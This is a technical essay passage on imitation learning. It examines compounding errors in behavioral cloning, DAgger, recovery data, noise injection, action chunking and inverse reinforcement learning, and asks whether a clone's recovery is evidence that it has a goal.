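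Shah and colleagues distinguish failures of capability from failures of goal by asking whether the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count it as capable if a little extra training is enough to make it do well there. By this standard, a clone that learns to return from the gravel after a few examples was already capable of returning, so its earlier failure looks more like a problem with its goal. But someone who thinks the clone only lacked data would take the same quick improvement as a sign that it already had the goal. Which interpretation is right depends partly on what the examples contain. Corrections by the expert would help both the copier and the misinformed planner, while neutral facts about how the car moves on gravel would help only the planner.

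## The argument that the clone only lacks data

Some argue that the clone drifts only because it lacks data, since its mistakes on gravel stop once a driver adds examples of what to do there. On this view, the drift is no evidence that the clone lacks the goal of staying in the lane.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, attribute the failures of robots that copy human operators to the data, which consist mostly of clean successes, and not to the learning algorithm or the model. Experiments support that diagnosis in many cases, though not in all. The inference that the clone has the expert's goal is much less secure, because examples from the gravel would also fix a clone that has no goal.

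### How DAgger collects the missing examples

DAgger takes its examples from the places where the clone actually goes. Ross and colleagues define it as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any first policy $\hat{\pi}_1$.
2. In round $i$, mix the expert and the current clone into $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat{\pi}_i$, so that the expert has control with probability $\beta_i$ and the clone has it otherwise.
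3. Drive with $\pi_i$ and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in every recorded state, including those the clone reached by mistake.
5. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train the next clone on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, keep the clone that does best in a validation test.

The first round typically uses $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes it ordinary cloning. In the simplest version, the clone has full control from the second round on, and the expert only supplies labels. If the car drifts onto the right-hand verge in round two, the next clone learns from the expert's steering for that verge. If that clone overcorrects and ends up on the left-hand verge, round three adds the expert's steering for that verge too.

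The guarantee depends on keeping the old data. In each round, training picks the policy that fits best on all the states so far. For suitable loss functions, the average error of a sequence of such choices approaches the error of the best single policy in hindsight, $\varepsilon_N$. At least one clone in the sequence must then do about that well on the states that it reaches itself. After a number of rounds of order $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors, some clone satisfies

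$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

and further rounds shrink the constant at the end. With $u=1$, $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$ and $T=100$, the main term is 0.1, while the worst case for plain cloning at the same error rate is $T^2\varepsilon = 10$. With $u=100$, where even the expert can't repair a mistake, the main term is 10 as well, so DAgger has no advantage. (Even with a small $u$, as Foster and colleagues showed, interaction need not help if cloning already works well.)

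The comparison makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because $\varepsilon_N$ and cloning's $\varepsilon$ are different quantities. DAgger's single policy has to fit both the lane and the verge, which may be harder than fitting the lane alone. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, an assumption that suits linear models but not deep networks.

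### A racing kart and a stuck Mario

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a person as the expert. The track floats in space, so karts can fall off. Their clone was a linear controller. Five times a second, it set the steering to a fixed weighted sum of the color values in a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples.

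The plain clone kept falling off the track, and training it on more of the expert's laps didn't help because nearly all of them were alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an older interactive method, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of each action. The clones received only features of the screen and of Mario's recent actions, and used a linear rule for each of four buttons. The plain clone often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from a distance, so the log contained no example of getting free from right beside one. DAgger's early clones got stuck in the same places, but the expert labeled those positions and later clones learned to get out.

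Each method ran for 20 rounds of 5,000 examples, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's best version, which halved the expert's share of control each round, covered 3,030 units on average. A version that gave the clone full control from the second round averaged 2,980 units, perhaps because its early data contained so many examples of Mario stuck in one spot.

DAgger's advantage was smaller in a handwriting task, where an earlier mistake can affect a prediction only through the previous letter. DAgger raised the share of characters identified correctly from 83.6 to 85.5 percent.

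In both games, the clone performed about as badly after training on more data of the same kind. If the clone lacks data, it lacks data from particular states, which a larger log won't necessarily include.

### Recovery examples without an expert on call

Asking an expert about every mistake takes a lot of the expert's time, and letting a bad clone drive a real car is dangerous. Pomerleau avoided both problems when he trained a clone to drive his van. His software shifted and rotated each camera image so that the van seemed to be off-center or pointing the wrong way. It then calculated which steering direction would take the van from that apparent position to the point on the road that the driver had been heading for.

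In 2016, engineers at Nvidia got a similar effect with two extra cameras, one on each side of the central camera. An image from the left camera looks like the view from a car that has drifted left. The engineers labeled such images with steering that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds.

Another method, DART, dates from 2017 and perturbs the expert's actions during the demonstrations (Park and Lee, 2026, *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*). The expert then has to correct the resulting deviations, so the log includes those corrections even though the clone has never driven.

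ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Waymo presented in 2018, learned partly from artificial deviations. Its developers displaced the car at one moment of a recorded drive and fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the displaced position, to the original end. They also penalized collisions and driving off the road during training, so the network's performance wasn't due to the synthetic recoveries alone.

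Park and Lee's method, PARS, trains policies without calculating a path back to the demonstration. Their robot-arm policies predict a sequence of future positions. During training, Park and Lee give the policy a false position for the arm, then require only the later part of the predicted sequence to match the demonstration. In a 20-step sequence, for instance, the first 8 steps might be unconstrained, and only the last 12 would have to match. This improved the average success rate across 51 simulated tasks and several types of policy.

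Filling in the free steps doesn't require planning toward a target, though it may look like it does. The policy outputs desired joint positions, and a separate controller moves the arm to them. For small displacements, a smooth blend between the arm's current position and the demonstrated path may be enough.

An engineer who uses altered images, side cameras, synthetic paths or PARS decides that a displaced car or arm should rejoin the recorded path. The clone can learn to return by copying the actions that this rule produces. Better recovery after such training is therefore good evidence that the clone had lacked these examples, but it is no evidence that the clone was already trying to return.

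### Human corrections for robots

*DreamVLA* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of amount and kind of data. It uses a simulated humanoid robot to compare three rounds of DAgger with the same number of trajectories from the expert alone, on four tasks with 100 trials each.

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert trajectories | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
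| 800 expert trajectories | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
| 800 trajectories, with three rounds of DAgger | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Four times as many expert trajectories made almost no difference. On tasks 1 and 4, only DAgger produced any successes. On the other two tasks, its leads of 6 and 12 points are about one and two standard errors, so they are weaker evidence.

On real robots, the usual method is HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses a version of it to teach clothes folding. The person typically continues the task from wherever the robot went wrong. In Hu and colleagues' method, which they thought would be more efficient, the person first moves the robot back to a position common in the original demonstrations, then completes the current step and ends the episode. The robot is still trained by plain imitation.

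Such backward moves are rare in ordinary data. Hu and colleagues found them in only 3.68 percent of episodes in a sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. After training on about 5 hours of data that included such moves, their two-armed robot hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. An earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75.0 percent on a similar task, though the robots differed, so the comparison is loose. On their own robot, the method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and it beat HG-DAgger.

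They attribute the gain to retries. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the robot can always return to a familiar position, it has a seven in eight chance of succeeding within three attempts. Policies that recovered more often did succeed more often, but they had generally also received more training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of retrying.

This training needs new labels only for the step that went wrong and the way back, since the original demonstrations cover the rest. The copier in the corridor also needs only those labels, because its table already contains the moves from the top of the ramp to the exit.

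A few corrections are often not enough. In *RePO-VLA* (2026), real two-armed robots trained on 200 expert demonstrations and 50 recovery episodes per task. The method improved on its starting model, but 50 episodes were too few for its full version to consistently beat a simpler one. With four times as much recovery data on two of the tasks, average success was 45 points higher than the starting model's in normal conditions and 55 points higher when the experimenters disturbed the robot.

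DAgger doesn't always help. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, found that it did better than cloning in a set of Atari games but no better in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They suggest that mistakes in MetaDrive are too hard to repair, which would make $u$ large. However, cloning was already the strongest of the existing methods there, with a fairly consistent expert and simple inputs, so there may have been little drift for DAgger to fix.

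### Language models that learn from their own mistakes

The same problem arises when a small language model, the student, imitates text from a larger one, the teacher. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives that the worst-case error here also grows with the square of the text's length.

On-policy distillation addresses compounding errors much as DAgger does, by having the teacher give feedback on the student's own outputs. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes this feedback as a target for each next token, given what the student has written so far.

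Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared this with plain imitation and with a method closer to DAgger. They trained student models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects by searching files, editing code and submitting a patch. In the DAgger version, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act at each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training goes on. The teacher provides its own action as a label at every turn, whoever acts.

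They trained the models on 2,338 tasks (fewer for a reinforcement-learning comparison) and tested them on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with automatic tests.

| Training | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitation of the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
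| DAgger version | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger version leads on-policy distillation by 1 to 1.5 standard errors for each student, assuming the results are independent. Its 6.4-point lead over imitation for the larger student is more convincing.

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of on-policy distillation to what happens early in training, when a weak student soon reaches states it can't recover from and the teacher ends up labeling those. With about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student solved 13 percent of a 100-task subset after on-policy distillation and 20 percent after the DAgger version.

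They also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in situations the student itself had reached. Under plain imitation, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The student that only imitated was therefore diverging from its teacher in situations where a score on the teacher's own runs could not detect it.

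### A cure that works with or without a goal

These results are good evidence that missing examples cause much of the drift. But the expert's corrections would also help the copier in the corridor, even though the copier would still be only a list of moves.

The Tux Kart controller is a real example of nearly the same thing. It computed its steering as a weighted sum of 1,425 color values, with no memory and no prediction of the effects of steering. DAgger changed only the weights. The kart then stayed on the track despite a wider range of errors, so it acquired a goal in the persistence sense. But it got that goal from the labels, so its improvement is no reason to think it had the goal before.

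Suppose that corrections would cure 95 percent of clones that have the goal and 90 percent of clones that don't. (These figures are invented.) If someone thinks a clone is 50 percent likely to have the goal, seeing corrections cure it should raise that probability to about 51 percent.

The cure also doesn't establish the weaker claim that the drift is no evidence against a goal. How much the drift counts against a goal depends on whether the clone recognized the gravel and knew how the car would respond there. We can learn little about this from the cure, because a label from the gravel gives the clone the right action as well as information about the place.

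The number of labels is more informative. A clone that had the goal and lacked only a few facts should need only a few examples, and *RePO-VLA* needed far more. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that DAgger-style training can take tens to hundreds of interactions and still produce corrections that don't generalize. This is weak evidence against the idea that today's robot clones have the goal and lack only a few facts, because regrasping a slippery object or pouring a liquid takes physical skill that even a learner with the goal has to practice.

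### Where the expert's competence comes from

DAgger relies on an expert that can act well in states its demonstrations never reached. Someone who doubts that the clone has a goal can ask how the expert does this without being given labels for those states.

The Mario planner never stood against an obstacle in its demonstrations, but its goal was to get through the stage, and it could simulate ways of doing so. *ARSTAG* (2026), a system that generates robot data in simulation, works similarly. Its expert reads the true positions of all objects, and when the software knocks the arm aside or makes a grasp fail, the expert computes a new plan for the same task. Only successful recoveries enter the training data.

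*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a document search model that looks for several passages in turn. A wrong passage stays in the model's query and causes errors in later steps. The training program can automatically label every state that follows such a mistake because it has the list of correct passages.

The objection is that these experts have a goal and an environment model, which the clone lacks. A clone with both could work out its own corrections, so its dependence on someone else's labels is evidence that it lacks at least one of them.

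That is true, but it doesn't show that the clone failed because it lacked the planner's goal. The Mario planner had a perfect simulator and access to the game's internal state, while the clone had features of the screen. A clone with the same goal but no simulator might have stayed stuck at the obstacle just as long.

The defender can also reply that many experts have practiced in the states they label. A human driver wandered around the lane as a beginner, long before any driving was recorded. The experts of Liu and colleagues were networks that had learned by trial and error, and they must have made many mistakes during training. Such a network can label off-path states without simulating anything at the time, because it has been in similar ones. The clone is trained only on what the expert does after all this practice.

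*ExpertGen* (2026) shows how much such practice can matter. It compares a cloned policy with one trained by reinforcement learning under disturbances. When random forces pushed the simulated robot's hand, the cloned policy lifted a banana in 1.9 percent of trials and the practiced one in 56.6 percent. For opening a drawer, the figures were 58.0 and 99.7 percent. Practice did not protect the policy completely. In a pear-pushing task, the forces lowered the practiced policy's success rate by 45 points and the clone's by 33.

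The reply is fair to the clone, but this kind of practice involves more than experience. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that achieve the task, so the policy learned what happens off the path and also had an objective that selected its responses there. A human beginner on the verge likewise wants to get back to the road. To test whether the clone lacked only experience, one would have to let it explore the gravel without rewards or labels and then see whether it steered back to the road. This would be much like giving the corridor learners neutral facts about the ramp.

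### Corrections for one error, tests on another

A more practical test is to give the clone a few labels for one kind of displacement and see whether it improves on another, unlabeled kind. The two kinds should require the same missing knowledge but different actions. For example, researchers could train a driving clone on the right-hand verge and test it on the left-hand one. A second clone should receive the same number of extra examples from ordinary driving, to rule out a general benefit from more training.

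Improvement on the left would be some evidence of a goal, but not decisive, because the corrections might have taught the clone a more general response, such as turning toward asphalt. That response would still be a goal in the persistence sense, but the clone would have acquired it from the corrections.

Several recent experiments come close to this design. *CARE* (2026) describes a benchmark with 50 corrective trajectories for each type of recovery. Its test states are new and come from failures that real policies tend to produce, with different objects, lighting and table textures, but the types of recovery are the ones in the training data. *EgoRecovery* (2026) also starts its tests from new failed positions, but the types of failure are the ones used in training. A clone could succeed in either test by extending copied responses to similar cases.

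*Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) reports that a robot tried to grasp an object again after closing its gripper on nothing. The robot may have been copying retries in its demonstrations rather than recovering spontaneously, because the operators who recorded them worked under deliberate disturbances and inevitably failed at times.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) uses the right kind of split, removing all the added training examples for one type of disturbance, keeping the other types, and testing on the missing one. But it tests a world model, which predicts the outcomes of a robot's actions. The experiment can show whether knowledge of failures carries over to a new type of disturbance, but not whether a clone would use that knowledge to recover.

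Bahety and colleagues report the broadest transfer from a handful of corrections. Their starting point is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. A person corrects it only 5 to 8 times per task and explains each correction in words, for example that the mug should stay upright. A second model turns the correction and the explanation into a cost function of the form

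$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\, C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate is 1 in situations where the correction is relevant and 0 elsewhere. The correction term measures how badly a motion violates the correction, the task term keeps the robot working on its task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The system steps in when the violation reaches a threshold, which is the smallest violation found in the moments before a person took over. The original network then generates several motions, the system predicts how each would move the relevant objects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

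On real robots, average task progress was 61.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. The corrections also transferred to new positions, objects and scenes without further labels.

One would expect this pattern from a system with a goal, but the cloned network's weights never changed. The network could already propose workable motions at least some of the time, though it did not reliably choose them. The improvement came from adding an explicit objective and a prediction of each motion's effects. Because Bahety and colleagues added both together, the result doesn't show which of the two the clone had been missing.

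## What knowing the objective adds, and what it does not

Bahety and colleagues gave their robot both an objective and a way to predict the effects of its motions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually combines the two as well, because it needs some knowledge of the environment to choose actions that score well on the reward function it infers. Learners with both can recover from states where clones fail, but it takes some care to find out whether the objective or the ability to predict is responsible.

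### From copying to planning, one step at a time

MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, built a learner with an adjustable *planning horizon* $h$, the number of steps it looks ahead before each decision. (This is separate from $T$, the length of the task.) Given a reward function $R$, the learner values an action by

$$Q^h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{h-1}(s')\big]$$

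This is the formula that Reddy and colleagues used for their players, limited to $h$ steps. It replaces the players' beliefs with $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the actual probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q^h(s,a)}$, where $\beta$ again sets how reliably it picks the best action. Training adjusts $R$ to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

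With $h=0$, the learner can't look ahead, so $R$ directly scores each action in each state, which is a form of behavioral cloning. With $h$ large enough to reach the end of the task, the method is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a 30-by-30 grid to reach a blue cell while avoiding obstacles of three other colors. It learned from four demonstrations. The researchers then tested it from two new starting points, and from a familiar starting point with the blue cell in a new place. The table gives the number of obstacles it hit.

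| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | New goal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree that copies actions | 1 | 4 | Never arrived |
| $h=0$ | Never arrived | Never arrived | Never arrived |
| $h=1$ | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| $h=6$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $h=45$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second experiment used a car at the bottom of a valley, with an engine too weak to climb straight out, so the car had to rock back and forth to gain speed. The single demonstration started high on the back slope and accelerated forward all the way out, so it never showed the rocking. Both copying learners failed to leave the valley, while the learner with $h=1$ got out in 147 steps. When the demonstration included backing up, the copying learners got out in 107 and 115 steps, faster than the planners' 134 and 139.

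In the third experiment, a lunar lander had to reach its pad from much farther away than in either demonstration. Both copying learners failed again. The planners took 242 steps with $h=1$, 115 with $h=3$ and 72 with $h=5$.

These are small tests with a handful of demonstrations and starting points, but looking ahead by even one step consistently made the difference between failing and succeeding in new states.

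The formula also contains an environment model, $P(s' \mid s,a)$. MacGlashan and Littman gave the learner the correct model, which the copying learners didn't have. They list needing a correct model as a limitation and leave learned or approximate models to future work. Going from $h=0$ to $h=1$ therefore adds one step of correct prediction as well as a reward for the predicted states. The experiments show that an objective and a model together help with recovery, but don't separate the effects of the two.

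The learners didn't always infer the expert's reward, either. In the valley, the learner with $h=1$ inferred a reward that favored the back slope at low speeds, because the car in the demonstration had been slowest there. So it backed up, ran forward, stalled and returned to the back slope. That put it in much the same position as at the start of the demonstration, and it drove out. The inferred reward was a strange version of the goal of leaving the valley, but with a correct model it was enough to get the car out.

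### Two systems that look the same in the demonstrations

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows how well a learner does with a correct objective and no model in tasks where states and actions are continuous quantities, such as positions and steering angles. The paper studies systems that seem unusually forgiving.

Their condition is *exponential stability*. Take two copies of a system that start in states $x_1$ and $x'_1$ and receive actions $u_k$ and $u'_k$. The system is exponentially stable if, for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

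$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

Under the first term, the effect of a difference in starting position fades over time, and under the second, so does the effect of each wrong action. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, for example, an initial offset of 10 centimeters shrinks to at most about 1.2 centimeters after 20 steps if both copies receive the same actions. Simchowitz and colleagues require this both of the system on its own and of the system with the expert in control.

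The core of the proof is a pair of such systems, each with its own expert. The state has two components, $x$ and $y$, and the action has two, $u$ and $v$. For one choice of the parameter, the systems are as follows, where $x^+$ and $y^+$ are the values of $x$ and $y$ at the next step.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ | $x^+ = 1.2x + 0.3y + u$ | $x^+ = -0.95x + 0.3y + u$ |
| Next $y$ | $y^+ = -0.3x + 0.6y + v$ | $y^+ = 0.6y + v$ |
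| Expert's $u$ | $-1.2x - 0.3y$ | $0.95x - 0.3y$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.3x$ | $0$ |

Each expert brings $x$ to zero in one step in its own system and lets $y$ shrink by 40 percent per step. If every demonstration starts with $x=0$, both experts choose $u=-0.3y$ and $v=0$, and both systems respond the same way. Even an unlimited number of these demonstrations can't show which system the learner is in.

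This becomes a problem once the clone has a small offset in $x$. If the clone is smooth, its response to a small enough offset is roughly proportional to the offset, so $u \approx ax - 0.3y$ for some number $a$. The next offset is then $(1.2+a)x$ in system 1 and $(a-0.95)x$ in system 2. The offset shrinks in system 1 only if $a$ is between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between $-0.05$ and $1.95$, so no value of $a$ works for both.

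The best compromise is $a=-0.125$, which makes the offset grow by 7.5 percent at each step in either system, to about 1,400 times its original size after 100 steps. A learner that uses one expert's rule instead risks choosing the wrong one. If it uses expert 1's rule in system 2, the offset switches sides and more than doubles at every step.

A clone could copy these linear rules exactly and never acquire an offset, so the full construction includes a source of initial error. Half of the demonstrations start in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curved function that finitely many examples determine only approximately. The expert goes from there to exactly $x=0$, but the clone ends up slightly to one side.

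Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the order of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states with $n$ demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the candidate problems, the clone's expected extra cost is at least a constant times

$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

$L$ limits how quickly the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how quickly that rate of change can itself change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 when $T$ is 100 steps and about 17,000 when $T$ is 200. The second term caps the guaranteed growth, and this cap is lower for policies that can change more abruptly.

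With discrete actions, copying errors grow at most polynomially with $T$. Those results depend on how often the clone matches the expert's action exactly, which is not a useful measure for a continuous action such as a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give a case where the clone's average error is as small as $1/n$ but its expected rate of exact matches is zero.

### What an objective cannot supply

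The theorem requires the learner's final policy to be smooth, memoryless, and either deterministic or random in a way that doesn't depend on the state. It places no restriction on how the learner finds that policy.

The bound applies as long as the learner cannot try out actions in the environment. It holds whether the learner clones the expert, infers a reward function and looks for a policy that maximizes it, or uses *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from a fixed log of actions and rewards. The cost function is the same for every candidate problem, so the bound holds even for a learner that knows the cost from the start. Such a learner knows which states are good, but may still not know whether a push to the left will move the system toward or away from them.

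The learner lacks the system's *dynamics*, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a learner that knew the dynamics could prevent the exponential growth in error by considering only policies that keep the true system stable, though the search might take a lot of computation. Rajaraman and colleagues similarly found that, for discrete states, an environment model reduced compounding error without revealing the reward. The learner here is much like the planner with a wrong map, except that the available demonstrations can't correct the map.

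A learner with a memory can sometimes discover the missing dynamics as it acts. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a single number as its state:

$$x_{t+1} = \xi\rho\,x_t + u_t$$

Here $\rho$ is larger than 1 and $\xi$ is either $1$ or $-1$, but the learner isn't told which. After one step, it can compute the product $\xi\rho = (x_2-u_1)/x_1$. Suppose the state starts at 0.01, the learner does nothing, and the next state is $-0.015$. The product is then $-1.5$, so adding $1.5x_t$ at each later step brings the state to zero and keeps it there. A clone that receives only the current state cannot do this, even if it is told that zero is the target.

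Knowing the objective helps in the version of the problem where the only goal is to keep the state near zero. Both two-number systems are stable on their own, so a learner that knew this goal could achieve it by doing nothing. In system 1, an offset in $x$ would first grow to about 1.6 times its original size, then fade. In both systems, the offset would be below 1 percent of its original size after 100 steps.

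In system 1, doing nothing works better than copying the expert because of the expert's term $-0.3y$. Without any control, a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down, and the negative $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert's term cancels this pull, which the expert doesn't need because it corrects $x$ in another way. A clone that copies the cancellation but not the correction loses the pull that would have brought $x$ back.

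The clone cannot infer from the log that it could safely ignore this part of the expert's behavior. A learner with the right objective could ignore it if it also knew that the system was stable by itself. That is much less than knowing the full dynamics, but it is still knowledge about the environment.

Simchowitz and colleagues saw the same effect in simulation. They measured how far the state moved in the direction where the expert keeps it at zero. Random actions led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but their errors didn't accumulate, and they eventually did better than every policy trained on the demonstrations. Plain cloning also got worse at controlling the system during training, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

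Doing nothing is no longer safe if the system is unstable without control. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the growth factor is $2^T$ up to a ceiling and the learner may use any policy at all, including one with memory and randomness. The expert can keep each of these systems stable, and the learner may know the cost function, but demonstrations alone still don't tell it enough. (This proof needs the state to have enough dimensions, a number that grows with the logarithm of $T$.)

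### Recovery without a goal

The policy that does nothing also shows that recovery is not enough to establish a goal. Its output is always zero, yet either of the two-number systems returns to zero after a push. Like the marble in the bowl, the system returns because of how it is built.

Many robot policies output a desired position for the hand, and a separate controller, running many times a second, moves the hand there. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* explains that this controller dampens small disturbances, so the policy is in effect acting on a stable system. When a robot recovers from a push, it is worth repeating the push with the policy's output held constant to test whether the controller alone brings the arm back. If it does, the first recovery was no evidence of a goal in the policy.

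Several methods reduce drift without adding a goal. In *action chunking*, for example, the policy observes the state once, outputs a sequence of actions, and carries out the whole sequence before it observes the state again. In a stable system, the effects of earlier errors fade during the sequence, and the policy can't make them worse by reacting badly to them.

The 2025 analysis proves that this removes the exponential growth if the system is stable by itself, the chunks are long enough, and the policy would stabilize some simulated version of the system, which need not be accurate. The total deviation from the expert's path is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, for any $T$. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of certain constants of the system, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

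The benefit of chunking comes from executing several actions without using new observations, not from predicting them together. The theorem's guarantee does not cover a policy that predicts 32 actions, executes the first and then predicts again. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate. But in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running animal that is unstable without control, chunking performed very badly.

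Chunking also makes the clone less responsive to its current state. Rosenblueth and colleagues tied purpose to negative feedback, and a chunking policy uses feedback less often. While it carries out a chunk, it resembles the goose that keeps pulling after the egg has gone. If chunking reduces drift, it can hardly do so by making the clone more goal-directed.

A second method is the *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them in stages into an action. Its randomness can depend on the state, so it is not one of the simple policies covered by the first theorem. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies drifted less than plain clones on the difficult stable system, and executing 4 or 8 actions at a time improved them further.

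Their system with the unknown sign shows how this kind of randomness can help. Suppose the policy tosses a coin at each step to choose between $u=\rho x$ and $u=-\rho x$. One of the two cancels the offset exactly, and the other multiplies it by $2\rho$. Once the offset is zero it stays zero, so the chance that any offset is left after 10 steps is 1 in 1,024, though in that case it is enormous. The policy doesn't identify the sign and has no goal. Real diffusion policies may not work this way, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe their evidence for the benefits of complex policies as preliminary.

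The third approach is to change the data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even plain cloning of smooth policies avoids exponential growth in error if the expert keeps the system stable and its states are spread widely enough around its usual path. In the two-number systems, for instance, a single example with an offset of $x=0.01$ and $y=0$ would be enough to distinguish the two experts, because expert 1 would respond with $u=-0.012$ and expert 2 with $u=0.0095$.

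*Noise injection*, the idea behind DART, deliberately produces such examples by randomly disturbing the expert's actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that an equal mix of clean and disturbed demonstrations is enough to replace the exponential growth with a factor of order $T$, even if the system is unstable without control. The result assumes that the expert, the clone and the dynamics are smooth.

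Random disturbances are enough because the noise affects the system in the same way as the clone's errors, through the actions. This makes it unnecessary to find the states that the clone actually reaches, as DAgger does. If the system greatly amplifies errors in some direction, it also amplifies the noise in that direction, so the log contains especially clear examples of how the expert responds there. The log contains fewer examples for directions in which errors die out, but fewer are needed there.

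The log must record the actions the expert intended. Training on the disturbed actions instead failed badly in HalfCheetah. The training data must also include clean demonstrations, because random disturbances tend to shift a nonlinear system's path slightly, and a clone that learns only from disturbed runs can retain an error that more data doesn't remove.

In HalfCheetah, noise injection with large enough noise performed about as well as methods that collect data in several rounds. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse than noise injection because its early clones reached such poor states. One round of well-chosen data can therefore achieve much of what repeated correction does. But as with DAgger, the expert supplies the corrections, so the improvement doesn't show that the clone had a goal.

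### Clones that receive the goal as an input

The clones discussed so far could learn the expert's aim only from the expert's actions, if they learned it at all. A *goal-conditioned clone* receives a target state $g$ as an input along with the current state $s$. Each training example takes a state $s$ and the action $a$ that followed it from a recorded trajectory, and uses a later state in the same trajectory as $g$. Training treats $a$ as a correct action for reaching $g$ and maximizes the average of $\ln \pi(a \mid s,g)$.

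*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such clones can join parts of different demonstrations, which is called *stitching*. For example, one driver in the log may go from home to the station, and another from the station to the airport. A person who had watched both drives could get from home to the airport. The clone has seen "home" as a starting point and "airport" as a goal, but never both in the same drive.

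More drives of the same kind don't help, because they never contain that pair. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't apply either, because the test includes combinations that have zero probability in training.

To test this, Ghugare and colleagues recorded policies that each moved around in their own region of a maze, then checked whether clones could reach goals in a different region. Two established methods did poorly. Ten times as much data hardly improved one of them, a transformer, and extra layers made no difference. Similar methods had done well on older maze datasets meant to test stitching, but Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test pairs in those datasets were already in the training data.

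They then altered the training examples. If a trajectory led to a goal, they looked for another trajectory that passed near that goal, and replaced the goal with a state farther along the second trajectory. In the driving example, the first turn out of the driveway becomes a demonstration of how to get to the airport. This improved one of the methods on five of six maze tasks. Across all the experiments, success rose by a factor of up to 2.5.

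The change added information about how two recorded routes meet, which is a small piece of an environment model, but it added no new drives. Because the information came as action labels, a lookup table indexed by state and goal would benefit too. The method also depends on a reliable way to judge which states are close. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may look close even though no short route connects them.

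Researchers have since tried other ways to supply the missing knowledge. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a clone's internal representations to match the environment's dynamics, to make it better at new combinations. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal and trains the policy to maximize it. That method doesn't use an explicit environment model, but the probability of reaching the goal after an action is partial knowledge of where the action leads.

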